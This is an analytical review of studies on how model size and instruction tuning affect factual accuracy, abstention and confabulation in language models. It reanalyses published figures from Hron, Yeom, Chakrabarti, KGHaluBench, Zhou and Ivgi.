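With most public models, outsiders can't tell whether a wrong answer concerns a fact the model never saw or one it saw and failed to retain. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training their own models only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. The models ranged from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary.

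Hron and colleagues trained models on their smallest dataset, about 6.5 million facts, for between 1 and 200 passes. They used up to 20 passes on a dataset ten times larger and one or two on the full set. Each fact appeared once per pass. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and let it fill in the object. They counted the object as a hallucination if the graph did not list it for that pair.

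On facts from the training data, larger models and longer training generally gave fewer errors. The largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% wrong on the smallest dataset, and reaching that rate took a model about ten times larger than a standard rule for efficient training would recommend. Getting close to the lowest error rate for a given model size took at least 20 passes through the data, whereas developers usually train on most of their data only once or a few times. With model size and the number of passes fixed, adding facts raised the error rate because the model had more to memorise.

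Always choosing the most likely answer, instead of drawing one at random according to the model's probabilities, cut the 5% to about 1.5%. But when a question had several valid answers, such as the tracks on an album, the models produced fewer of them.

No model got its error rate below 50% on facts that Hron and colleagues had held back from training. Long training eventually made these errors more common, even as it reduced errors on the facts in the training data. This fits the theoretical argument, since neither size nor repetition can supply a fact that is missing from the training data and can't be inferred from it. But these models never saw an example of abstention, so the experiment measures memory and provides little evidence about whether a model of a given size would answer or abstain.

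In the second part of the study, Hron and colleagues trained detectors to spot each model's false answers. Some detectors read the complete answer, and others used the model's internal state at each token. Their accuracy tended to rise with the size of the model under test, but this is misleading. If only 5% of answers are false, a detector that never flags an answer as false is right 95% of the time.

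Hron and colleagues therefore relied on the area under the precision-recall curve. This score combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that the detector flags. The score was lowest for the largest models, and the researchers concluded that larger models make fewer errors but the remaining errors are harder to detect.

That conclusion rests on a score that depends on how common errors are, although Hron and colleagues treat it as independent of this. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.5 when half the answers are false and about 0.05 when 5% are. So the score would tend to fall as models improved, even if their errors were no harder to spot. The models were also tiny by current standards, and their training data lacked the varied repetition of ordinary text. If the finding holds for larger models, it matters for abstention, because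 a model must in effect detect its own errors in advance to decline the right questions.

### Separate predictions for accuracy and abstention

For models with similar training, accuracy should rise roughly with the logarithm of size. The gain should be greatest for moderately rare facts, since even small models recall the most common ones and no model can learn facts missing from its training data.

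Neither the theory nor Hron's experiment predicts how abstention should change with size. If post-training rewards accuracy alone, models of every size should answer nearly everything, and wrong answers should fall as models grow. If post-training penalises errors, larger models should abstain less because they know more, and wrong answers could rise or fall.

False answers could become more common as models grow even if every model judged its own knowledge perfectly. If models answer only when they have at least a 75% chance of being right, a small model that never reaches that threshold answers nothing and makes no errors. A larger one might answer 60 questions in 100 and get as many as 15 wrong. It would give more false answers than the small model without being any worse at recognising what it doesn't know.

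## Tuned models of one family compared by size on questions with known answers

Released model families offer a more direct test than theory or small purpose-trained models, because their makers have trained every size to follow instructions. Accuracy figures for these families are easy to find, but figures that separate wrong answers from abstentions are much rarer.

### Short answers from Qwen and Llama models

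Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models, five from the Qwen line and four from the Llama line. They gave each model 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open and pooled the results into one score. The software always picked the most likely next token, so the replies were not randomly sampled.

| Model | Release | Correct | Not correct | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
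| Qwen 0.8B | 3.5 | 8.3% | 91.7% | |
| Qwen 2B | 3.5 | 11.0% | 89.0% | 7 points |
| Qwen 4B | 3.5 | 24.6% | 75.4% | 45 points |
| Qwen 9B | 3.5 | 29.4% | 70.6% | 14 points |
| Qwen 72B | 2.5 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 8 points |
| Llama 1B | 3.2 | 14.8% | 85.2% | |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 31.4% | 68.6% | 35 points |
| Llama 8B | 3.1 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 3 points |
| Llama 70B | 3.1 | 44.7% | 55.3% | 13 points |

The last column shows the gain in accuracy over the next smaller model, divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sizes, so that steps of different lengths can be compared. From Llama 8B to 70B, for example, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while size grew by a factor of 8.75. The logarithm of 8.75 is 0.94, so the gain is 12.6 points per tenfold increase in size.

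Accuracy rises at every step in both families. Over the full range, the gain averages about 14 points per tenfold increase in model size for Qwen and 16 for Llama. The "not correct" column includes any abstentions, so its steady fall adds no information beyond accuracy.

The figures don't establish that accuracy levels off as models grow, although the curve seems to flatten in two places. Llama gains only 1.4 points from 3B to 8B, and Qwen gains 7 points from 9B to 72B, almost half of its size range on a logarithmic scale. In both steps, the larger model comes from an older release than the smaller one. If the newer release has better small models, the curve will look flat there even if size still helps. Li found no general tendency for newer models to know more than older ones of the same size, but individual releases can still differ. From 8B to 70B, where both Llama models belong to release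 3.1, the gain rises to 13 points per tenfold increase in size.

Yeom and colleagues write in their main text that they compressed the smaller Qwen models to 4 bits per parameter, but in an appendix they write that they used the usual 16. If they did compress the models and this lowered their accuracy, the true gain from 9B to 72B is even smaller than the gain in the table.

Without abstention counts, it isn't certain whether the wrong-answer rate rose or fell with model size. Llama 70B failed to answer 55.3% of the questions correctly, so its wrong-answer rate can't be higher than that. Llama 1B could have given fewer wrong answers than Llama 70B only if its abstention rate was at least 30 points higher. For the smallest and largest Qwen models, the required difference is 28 points. Yeom and colleagues don't mention inviting the models to abstain, so differences this large seem unlikely,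 and wrong answers probably did fall with size on these questions.

### Published scores on harder questions

On SimpleQA, even fairly large open models know few of the answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracy for all four tuned models in the family:

- 2.2% for the 1B model
- 4.0% for the 4B model
- 6.3% for the 12B model
- 10.0% for the 27B model

The previous generation, Gemma 2, scored 2.8% at 2B, 5.3% at 9B and 9.2% at 27B. Among Google's closed models, the more capable tier also scored higher, though Google doesn't publish their sizes. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 8.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 24.9%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.9% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 44.3%.

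Accuracy rises with size on hard questions as well as on easier ones, but the curves have different shapes. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3 gains 3 points per tenfold increase in size between 1B and 4B, 5 points between 4B and 12B, and 10 points between 12B and 27B. Gemma 2's gain also grows, from 4 points to 8. This fits the idea that small models mostly store common facts. Few SimpleQA questions are about such facts, so a model has to be fairly large before extra size lets it answer many more of them. But the larger Gemma 3 models also trained on more text, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B, so size is not the only cause of the gain.

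For confabulation, the small gain in accuracy matters more than the shape of the curve. From 1B to 27B, the share of SimpleQA questions that Gemma 3 failed to answer correctly fell only from 97.8% to 90.0%. That share includes abstentions, so if the 27B model's abstention rate was 8 points lower than the 1B model's, it gave more wrong answers. A difference of that size is quite possible, since Pan and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B refused 16% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt allowed it to. On the TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions, the abstention rate would have to fall by about 30 points to cancel out the Llama family's gain in accuracy.

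Google DeepMind trains Gemma 3 to abstain, using post-training examples that encourage hedging and refusals. It says these examples improved scores on factuality tests without lowering other scores. But its SimpleQA results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether this training worked equally well at every size.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of post-training data but gives no SimpleQA or TriviaQA scores for any of the five sizes. The smallest model, with 2.3B effective parameters (5B including extra lookup tables), roughly matches Gemma 3 27B on the report's general benchmarks, doing better in mathematics and coding and worse on a broad multiple-choice exam. Most of these tests depend heavily on reasoning. A SimpleQA score would show whether the small model had also caught up in factual knowledge, and Li's results suggest that it probably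 had not.

The SimpleQA comparisons that count abstentions give mixed results. Wrong answers fell slightly from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-235B in Pan and colleagues' test, but rose sharply from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3 Opus in Wei and colleagues'. Larger models probably give fewer wrong answers on easier questions, where accuracy rises by tens of points. On hard questions, whether they do depends on how often they abstain, which most developers don't report.

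### Where false claims appear in a long answer

A long answer contains many claims, and an early mistake may affect the later ones. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that this problem gets worse with model size and concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The study covers 11 models: six from the Qwen3 family (0.6B to 32B), three from Llama (1B to 8B), and two from OLMo-3, a family from the research institute Ai2 (7B and 32B).

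Chakrabarti had the models write biographies of 64 people from FActScore and responses about 401 open-ended topics from LongFact++ and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations. People had brought up the WildHallucinations subjects in real conversations with chatbots, and half of those subjects have no Wikipedia page. Anthropic's Claude split each response into separate claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported. It used web search for the first two collections and web pages already gathered for WildHallucinations for the third. Nobody checked a sample of its labels by hand.

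Chakrabarti then estimated how the chance of a false claim changes between the start of a response and its end. The "initial gap" is the estimated share of claims that are false at the very start. "Degradation" is the relative rise from there to the end:

degradation = (end rate − start rate) / start rate

For biographies by Qwen3-32B, the initial gap is 13.8% and the degradation is 229.6%, so the end rate is 13.8% × (1 + 2.296), or about 45%. The table gives the start rates for all 11 models and the end rates calculated this way.

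| Model | Biographies: start | Biographies: degradation | Biographies: end | LongFact++: start | LongFact++: end | WildHallucinations: start | WildHallucinations: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% | 2% | 99% | 63% | 72% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 6% | 95% | 38% | 57% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 39% | 92% | 27% | 49% | 59% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 63% | 69% | 21% | 42% | 50% | 87% |
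| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 127% | 36% | 19% | 34% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 230% | 45% | 11% | 28% | 45% | 85% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 44% | 63% | 72% | 32% | 45% | 63% | 91% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 28% | 25% | 35% | 14% | 32% | 51% | 77% |
| Llama 1B | 69% | 35% | 94% | 51% | 64% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama 3B | 36% | 53% | 54% | 35% | 55% | 69% | 84% |
| Llama 8B | 10% | 174% | 29% | 26% | 46% | 45% | 87% |

On all three collections, the largest model in each family ends with a lower rate of false claims than the smallest. In the biographies, Qwen3-32B's highest rate, 45%, is below Qwen3-0.6B's lowest, 97%. A simpler straight-line fit, which Chakrabarti also reports, puts the end rates at 43% and 93%. So bigger models are not less reliable if reliability means how much of the answer is true.

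The end rate doesn't fall with every increase in size, though. In the biographies, it is higher for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-14B, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish a real difference. On WildHallucinations, the larger models lose most of their advantage by the end of the response. The gap between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B shrinks from 44 points to 7. The subjects are often obscure, and larger models may know the basic facts about them but few of the details needed for a long answer.

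Chakrabarti reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with size, which matches the rise from 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B to 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. Much of that growth comes from measuring degradation relative to each model's starting error rate. If 90% of a model's claims are false at the start, that rate can rise by at most 11% in relative terms, to 100%, whereas a starting rate of 14% can rise about sevenfold.

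Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. In the biographies, the odds of a false claim roughly double over a response by Qwen3-0.6B and grow about fivefold for Qwen3-32B. But in the other two families they grow less for the larger model, by a factor of 3.4 for Llama 8B against 6.6 for Llama 1B, and by 1.4 for OLMo 32B against 3.2 for OLMo 7B. On LongFact++, which has many more topics, the odds rise more steeply for the largest model in every family than for the smallest. In Qwen3, they grow by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest model and 3.1 for the largest. The accuracy of larger models may well decline faster within an answer, but the effect is much smaller than 39-fold and does not appear in every test.

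The number of false claims also depends on the length of the answer. In the biographies, Qwen3-0.6B made 4.5 claims per response on average and Qwen3-32B made 7.9. Multiplying each model's average by its overall share of false claims gives a rough count of false claims per biography: about 4 at 0.6B, between 5 and 6 at 1.7B, about 5 at 4B, and just under 3 at both 14B and 32B. A typical biography by the 1.7B model thus contains more false claims than one by the 0.6B model, although a larger share of the 1.7B model's claims are true.

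Larger Qwen3 models also abstained more often when writing biographies. Chakrabarti counts a biography with no checkable claims as an abstention, and the rate was 11% to 14% for the three largest models and 0% to 3% for the three smallest. Pan and colleagues found the opposite on SimpleQA, where Qwen3-235B refused far less often than Qwen3-32B. The relation between size and abstention can therefore depend on the task and the sizes compared, even within one family.

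### Whether one false claim leads to another

Chakrabarti tested whether false claims tend to follow one another in the LongFact++ responses of four Qwen3 models. The test divides the chance that a claim is false when the previous claim was false by the chance that it is false when the previous claim was true. Chakrabarti used only responses with at least one true and one false claim, so that topics a model knew nothing about would not inflate the result.

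| Model | Next claim false after a true claim | Next claim false after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

From the 0.6B model to the 8B model, the chance of a false claim falls with size, both after a true claim and after a false one. It falls proportionally faster after a true claim, so the ratio of the chance after a false claim to the chance after a true one rises steadily. Chakrabarti concludes from this ratio that larger models compound their mistakes more, but in percentage points, a preceding false claim makes almost the same difference at 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

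The steady rise also depends on how the software picks tokens. The figures in the table come from random draws weighted by the model's probabilities. When Chakrabarti had the software always pick the most likely token, on a smaller set of 32 prompts, the ratio went from 1.43 at 0.6B to 2.14 at 4B, then fell to 1.66 at 8B and was 1.79 at 14B. It stayed above 1 at every size, so false claims still come in runs, but the link with size is weaker.

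These figures don't establish that one false claim causes the next. A response may move from a well-known part of a topic to an obscure one, where the model would get several claims in a row wrong anyway. Leaving out responses that are entirely true or entirely false doesn't rule this out, because a single response can cover both parts. This could also explain the rise in false claims towards the end, if long answers tend to start with the best-known facts.

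Chakrabarti also tried to test the cause by intervening while a model was writing. A larger model from the same family computed probabilities for each next token. When the smaller model gave the larger model's preferred token a much lower probability than the larger model did, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's probabilities over the next couple of tokens. The adjustment made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, while holding their average disagreement constant. This reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% in six models. Chakrabarti picked the best of several settings for each model afterwards, and describes the results as a ceiling on what the method could achieve. The results show that guidance from a larger model can prevent errors, but they don't isolate the effect of an earlier false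 claim.

In a more direct version of the experiment, Chakrabarti found places where a model had made two false claims in a row and adjusted only the words between them. The second claim then came out true in 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the strength of the adjustment. But because Chakrabarti selected only cases where the second claim was originally false, almost any change to the text would have produced some true claims. The share of claims after a false one that were true was 32% in ordinary responses and 21–28% after the adjustment for Qwen3-1.7B, 40% and 50–52% for Qwen3-4B, and 50% and 33–39% for Qwen3-8B, so only the 4B model did better than usual. The comparison is rough because the selected topics may have been harder than average, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that false claims cause further ones.

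### Getting the subject right and getting the details right

A model's long answer may describe the wrong person altogether, or describe the right person but get a date wrong. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of error separately in 25 models. Its software picks random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Each model answered ten sets of 150 questions.

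To grade the responses, a small language model first picks out abstentions. The software then compares each remaining response with the subject's Wikipedia description and, if the two are not similar enough, marks the response as about the wrong subject. For responses that pass, other models check whether each of the three details is correct. A detail that the response leaves out counts as incorrect, so some of these errors are omissions rather than confabulations. The subject check agreed with human judges 79% of the time, and the detail check agreed 88% of the time.

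Robertson and colleagues compared five open models of 8B to 32B parameters with larger proprietary models. The open models got the subject wrong in about 55% of attempted answers, compared with 12% for the larger models. They also got about 52% of the checked details wrong, compared with 27%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better at recognising what a question is about but still have difficulty recalling specifics. About 40% of the larger models' responses that passed the subject check had exactly one detail wrong, and such an answer may mislead a reader more easily than one about the wrong person.

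That comparison mixes models from different makers, but the results also include pairs from the same family, and the table shows four of these pairs. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the details requested, calculated from the published rates. If a response is about the wrong subject, all three details count as wrong.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong or missing | Wrong subject, of attempted answers | Wrong details, where the subject was right |
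|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 31% | 50% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% | 38% | 22% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17% | 14% | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 8% | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 11% | 56% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 27% | 39% | 34% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 50% | 17% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 10% | 27% | 8% | 24% |

The pattern that Robertson and colleagues describe holds within all three open families. From Llama 8B to 405B, subject errors fell by three quarters and detail errors by about half. From the smaller to the larger model in the Qwen3 pair and in OpenAI's gpt-oss pair, subject errors fell by more than half and detail errors by only about a fifth.

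The slower improvement on details may be partly because the software checks details only for subjects that a model has recognised. A small model recognises mostly famous subjects, while a larger one also recognises obscure ones, whose details are harder to recall. If the software checked both models on the same subjects, the larger one would probably show a bigger improvement.

Abstention strongly affects the totals. Llama 405B abstained more than Llama 8B and also gave more correct details, so its share of wrong or missing details was 22%, compared with 50% for the 8B model. Qwen3-235B abstained less than Qwen3-30B, but its accuracy was so much higher that it still gave fewer wrong details. The 235B model is also a later update, so size may not explain the whole improvement. gpt-oss-120B gave more than twice as many correct details as gpt-oss-20B, but its abstention rate was 17 points lower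 and its share of wrong details was almost the same.

Two models of similar size can also differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B recognised the subject equally often, in 38.8% of questions. But Llama abstained on 31% and Gemma on 3%, so Gemma described the wrong subject in 59% of its responses and Llama in 30%.

The KGHaluBench results also help explain why Yeom and colleagues' Qwen series improved little at its largest size. Qwen2.5-72B gave only 22% of the requested details correctly, compared with 47% for Llama 3.3 70B, and both models rarely abstained. The 72B Qwen model seems to have unusually little factual knowledge for its size, which would flatten the Qwen curve between 9B and 72B even if larger models generally continue to improve.

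GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 are the only pair in the table in which wrong details clearly increased. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but GPT-5-mini is presumably the smaller model. GPT-5 gave nearly twice as many correct details and was slightly more accurate on the details of subjects it recognised. But it abstained on 10% of questions, compared with 50% for GPT-5-mini, and its share of wrong or missing details was 27%, compared with 17%.

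## What instruction tuning changes: fewer evasions and more decisive errors

GPT-5 abstained on far fewer KGHaluBench questions than GPT-5-mini, but the two models may differ in post-training as well as size. One way to isolate the effect of post-training is to give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did this for nine pairs in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), and also tested 14 other models. The models they tested came out between 2020 and 2023.

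### Base and tuned models from 2020 to 2023

The 32 models belong to three families.

| Family | Maker | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | GPT-3 at 0.35B, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B | Three later versions of the 175B model, GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of GPT-4 |
| LLaMA | Meta | LLaMA at 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B; Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B | Llama 2 chat at 7B, 13B and 70B |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open research project | Six sizes from 0.56B to 176B | BLOOMz at the same six sizes |

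The tuned models here were trained in quite different ways. BLOOMz was trained on a mixture of tasks written as instructions. Llama 2 chat was also trained on human preferences and for safety.

Zhou and colleagues gave the models five sets of tasks:

- **Addition:** sums of numbers with up to 100 digits.
- **Anagrams:** scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters.
- **Locality:** questions such as which city less than 27 km from Toronto has the most people.
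- **Science:** multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level.
- **Transforms:** 73 ways of reworking a supplied text, such as shortening the keynotes in a conference timetable.

Only the locality questions resemble the closed-book recall that SimpleQA tests, and even they require some reasoning about distance. The science questions partly test facts, but a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The study is therefore better evidence about how readily models answer in general than about how often they make up facts.

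The models received each question in 15 different wordings, which produced about 4.2 million replies. Software rules sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant ones. The tuned models avoided far fewer questions than the base models. They gave more correct answers but also many more incorrect ones. Avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, the last of the three tuned 175B versions, and wrong answers increasingly took its place. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less.

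Zhou and colleagues also plotted the results against training compute, which reflects both model size and the quantity of data. Correct answers became more common as compute grew. Wrong answers did not decrease in the tuned models, and they increased considerably in the base models. The conditional wrong-answer rate H, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, rose steeply. They call this tendency "ultracrepidarianism", an old word for giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

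For the tuned models, a rise in H does not mean more wrong answers, since the extra correct answers may simply have replaced abstentions.

### What the pairs can separate

The two models in a pair share their original training data and design, so differences between them should come from tuning. The largest BLOOMz model is a partial exception, because the researchers compressed it to fit their hardware. The base models also allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes. For example, all four GPT-3 base models trained on 300 billion tokens, and all three Llama 2 base models trained on 2 trillion.

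Both size and tuning vary across the full GPT series. The largest GPT-3 base model and its three tuned versions all have 175B parameters, so size can't explain any change in avoidance among them. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, which also had more safety training and an output filter. Nobody can tell from this series how much size contributed to GPT-4 almost never avoiding questions.

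Zhou and colleagues count a reply as avoidant if the model declines to answer or produces something that is not an answer, and base models mostly did the second. Suppose a base model gives a readable answer to 40 questions in 100, gets 10 of them right, and continues the other 60 with irrelevant text. After tuning, it answers all 100 and gets 25 right. A quarter of its answers are correct in both cases, but the number of wrong answers rises from 30 to 75. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that tuning made the model worse at detecting questions it can't answer, since the base model showed no sign of detecting them.

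When tuned models avoided a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason. But this improvement was inconsistent and far too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

Ideally, a model would also avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by people's estimates of how likely an average person would be to fail it. As difficulty rose, errors became more common but avoidance mostly did not, with a few weak exceptions such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. The models also got easy questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right.

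### Whether people notice the wrong answers

A plausible wrong answer does more harm than an irrelevant one if the reader believes it. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues showed models' replies to people recruited online, who marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The worrying mistake is marking a wrong answer as correct. According to a news report, SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024), the rate of such mistakes was about 10% for easy questions and 40% for difficult ones.

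People could tell which questions were hard, but they still trusted the answers too much. They reliably caught errors only in easy sums and in a wider range of anagrams, where the reply itself is easy to check. Most factual answers can't be checked this way, because a false date looks like a true one. However, most participants were not experts in the subjects, and specialists might do better in their own field.

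### The dispute over newer models

Outside researchers praised the study but questioned how far it applied to current systems. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia noted that sums, anagrams and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for such tasks. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* published the paper more than a year after receiving it. He expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are technically similar to their predecessors, but not necessarily for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. When he tried some of the paper's prompts on o1-preview, it did much better than GPT-4 had.

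Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted dozens of examples in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still showed the same problems, including failing to decline tasks they could not do. Both sides relied on hand-picked prompts, so neither established how common the failures were. The SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues are more informative about abstention after 2023, since Claude 3 Haiku declined most questions and GPT-4o almost none. Tuning had nearly eliminated avoidance in OpenAI's models of the time, but it does not always have that effect.

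### From repetition to invented facts

Base models seldom say that they don't know an answer, and what they do instead depends on how capable they are. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied this with the Pythia models, eight base models of up to 12B parameters. They were all trained on the same data in the same way, which makes them one of the cleanest available series for comparing model sizes.

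The main test has 95 questions, each with several short answers. A typical prompt introduces a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings for the model to fill in, although there are only five. Ivgi and colleagues counted each item as correct, invented or repeated. The smaller Pythia models recalled a few facts and then repeated them. The larger ones recalled more facts, repeated themselves less and invented more.

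Asking for 25 colours pushes a model to make things up, so Ivgi and colleagues also removed the number from the prompt. Repeated items still fell from 16.4 per list in the smaller models to 9.7 in the larger ones, and invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

Another test used prompts about subjects that do not exist. One was a request for 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, a made-up name. Invented items accounted for about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger models, and no Pythia model abstained.

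An item counts as invented only the first time it appears, and as a repetition after that. On a full list of 25, 15% is about four different false titles and 30% about eight. But if a small model keeps repeating the same four false titles, everything on its list is still false. So the larger models made up more different titles on these questions without making more false statements. Their lists are also more convincing, because anyone can see that something is wrong when a list repeats itself.

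Longer training and more random token sampling also produced this shift. When Ivgi and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B at different points in its training, it mostly repeated itself early on and invented more later. With more random sampling, Pythia 12B repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct facts.

Instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 tended to repeat fewer facts and invent more than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception. After tuning, it often ended the list early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer invented facts but also fewer correct ones. The share of its facts that were invented was about the same or slightly higher.

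Nearly all the tuned models invented more facts when told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they ran out. Examples worked better for some base models. After seeing three short lists, each followed by a change of topic, Llama 2 and Llama 3 often changed topic too, but the share of invented facts still grew with model size.

### How much probability the right answer had

A finished reply doesn't show whether the model nearly gave the right answer, so Yeom and colleagues examined the probabilities their Qwen and Llama models used to generate replies.

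In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which can start with any of several tokens. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" (as in "Cathedral") 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Including rarer forms, the total for the correct answer was 0.501. But the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.312. The software picked "Mos", so the model answered wrongly even though the accepted first tokens were more likely in total.

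Yeom and colleagues called a wrong answer a commitment failure if the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted name added up to at least 0.2. The share of errors that are commitment failures grows with model size, from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in the largest Qwen model and 47% in the largest Llama model. From this they conclude that larger models "also misfire more often on what they know."

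Shares of errors can be misleading when the number of errors is falling, so the table also gives commitment failures as a share of all 3,000 questions. The last column gives the share of questions that the model got wrong among those where the accepted first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. These figures come from the counts that Yeom and colleagues published. "Errors" includes any abstentions.

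| Tuned model | Commitment failures, of errors | Commitment failures, of all questions | Other errors, of all questions | Wrong when accepted first tokens had at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 16% | 15% | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen 2B | 17% | 16% | 74% | 62% |
| Qwen 4B | 26% | 20% | 56% | 46% |
| Qwen 9B | 32% | 22% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen 72B | 41% | 26% | 38% | 43% |
| Llama 1B | 16% | 13% | 72% | 50% |
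| Llama 3B | 28% | 19% | 49% | 39% |
| Llama 8B | 33% | 22% | 45% | 41% |
| Llama 70B | 47% | 26% | 29% | 38% |

Commitment failures become more common with size, rising from 15% to 26% of all questions in Qwen and from 13% to 26% in Llama. But other errors fall by much more, so total errors fall. The last column is also evidence against Yeom and colleagues' conclusion. When the accepted first tokens have a substantial probability, larger models usually answer correctly more often than small ones do. They have more commitment failures because they give those tokens a substantial probability on many more questions.

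A probability of 0.2 on the right first token also doesn't mean that the model had learned the answer, as Yeom and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer is Adam Smith, a model about to write "Adam Levine" also gives "Adam" a high probability. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token is acceptable but the continuation is wrong. In Qwen 9B, even when the accepted first tokens had a total probability of 0.8 or more, 31% of the answers were wrong.

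Some of these errors may be correct answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names. In the two largest tuned models, about 80% of the answers that began acceptably and then went wrong matched an accepted name for at least two tokens, compared with about half in the two smallest. Correct but unlisted answers would look the same. As models make fewer real mistakes, such grading faults will account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

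The clearest cases are those in which the most likely first token could not begin any accepted name, as with "Mos". They are rare, at between 3% and 6% of all questions for every tuned model. In these cases, the probability of the wrong token rises with size in tuned models:

- from 0.31 at 0.8B to 0.57 at 72B in Qwen
- from 0.33 at 1B to 0.49 at 70B in Llama

In base models, the average probability stays near 0.3. It goes from 0.26 to 0.33 across the Llama sizes, and is 0.27 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.31 for the largest. (The base Qwen models in between produced too few such cases for a reliable average.) Larger tuned models are therefore more confident in these errors, that is, they assign them a higher probability, and size alone does not seem to explain this.

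Split probability, as in the Saint Basil's example, is mainly a problem for small models and base models. In large tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability usually falls on one form, and the wrong token is still more probable. When Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of each answer's forms before choosing, they corrected about 6% of the clear cases in the largest base models but only about 2% in their tuned versions.

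Tuning can't fully explain the growing share of commitment failures, because that share also rises in the Llama base models, from 18% at 1B to 40% at 70B. For Qwen 72B, it is 42% before tuning and 41% after. For Llama 70B, the share is higher after tuning, at 47%, and a stricter threshold widens the gap. If the accepted first tokens must have a total probability of at least 0.4, commitment failures make up 37% of errors for the tuned model and 20% for the base model.

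### Calibration before and after tuning

A high probability on a wrong token does more damage when probabilities no longer show which answers to trust. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models were well calibrated when asked in a suitable format. According to Ivgi and colleagues' summary of that paper, the models, especially the larger ones, could also assess what they did not know. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

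Later work mostly supports the idea that tuning damages calibration. Yeom and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, who found that alignment training makes models overconfident and their answers less varied. The self-knowledge found in base models may not be universal either, since Ivgi and colleagues cite a 2024 study that did not find it in some popular open models.

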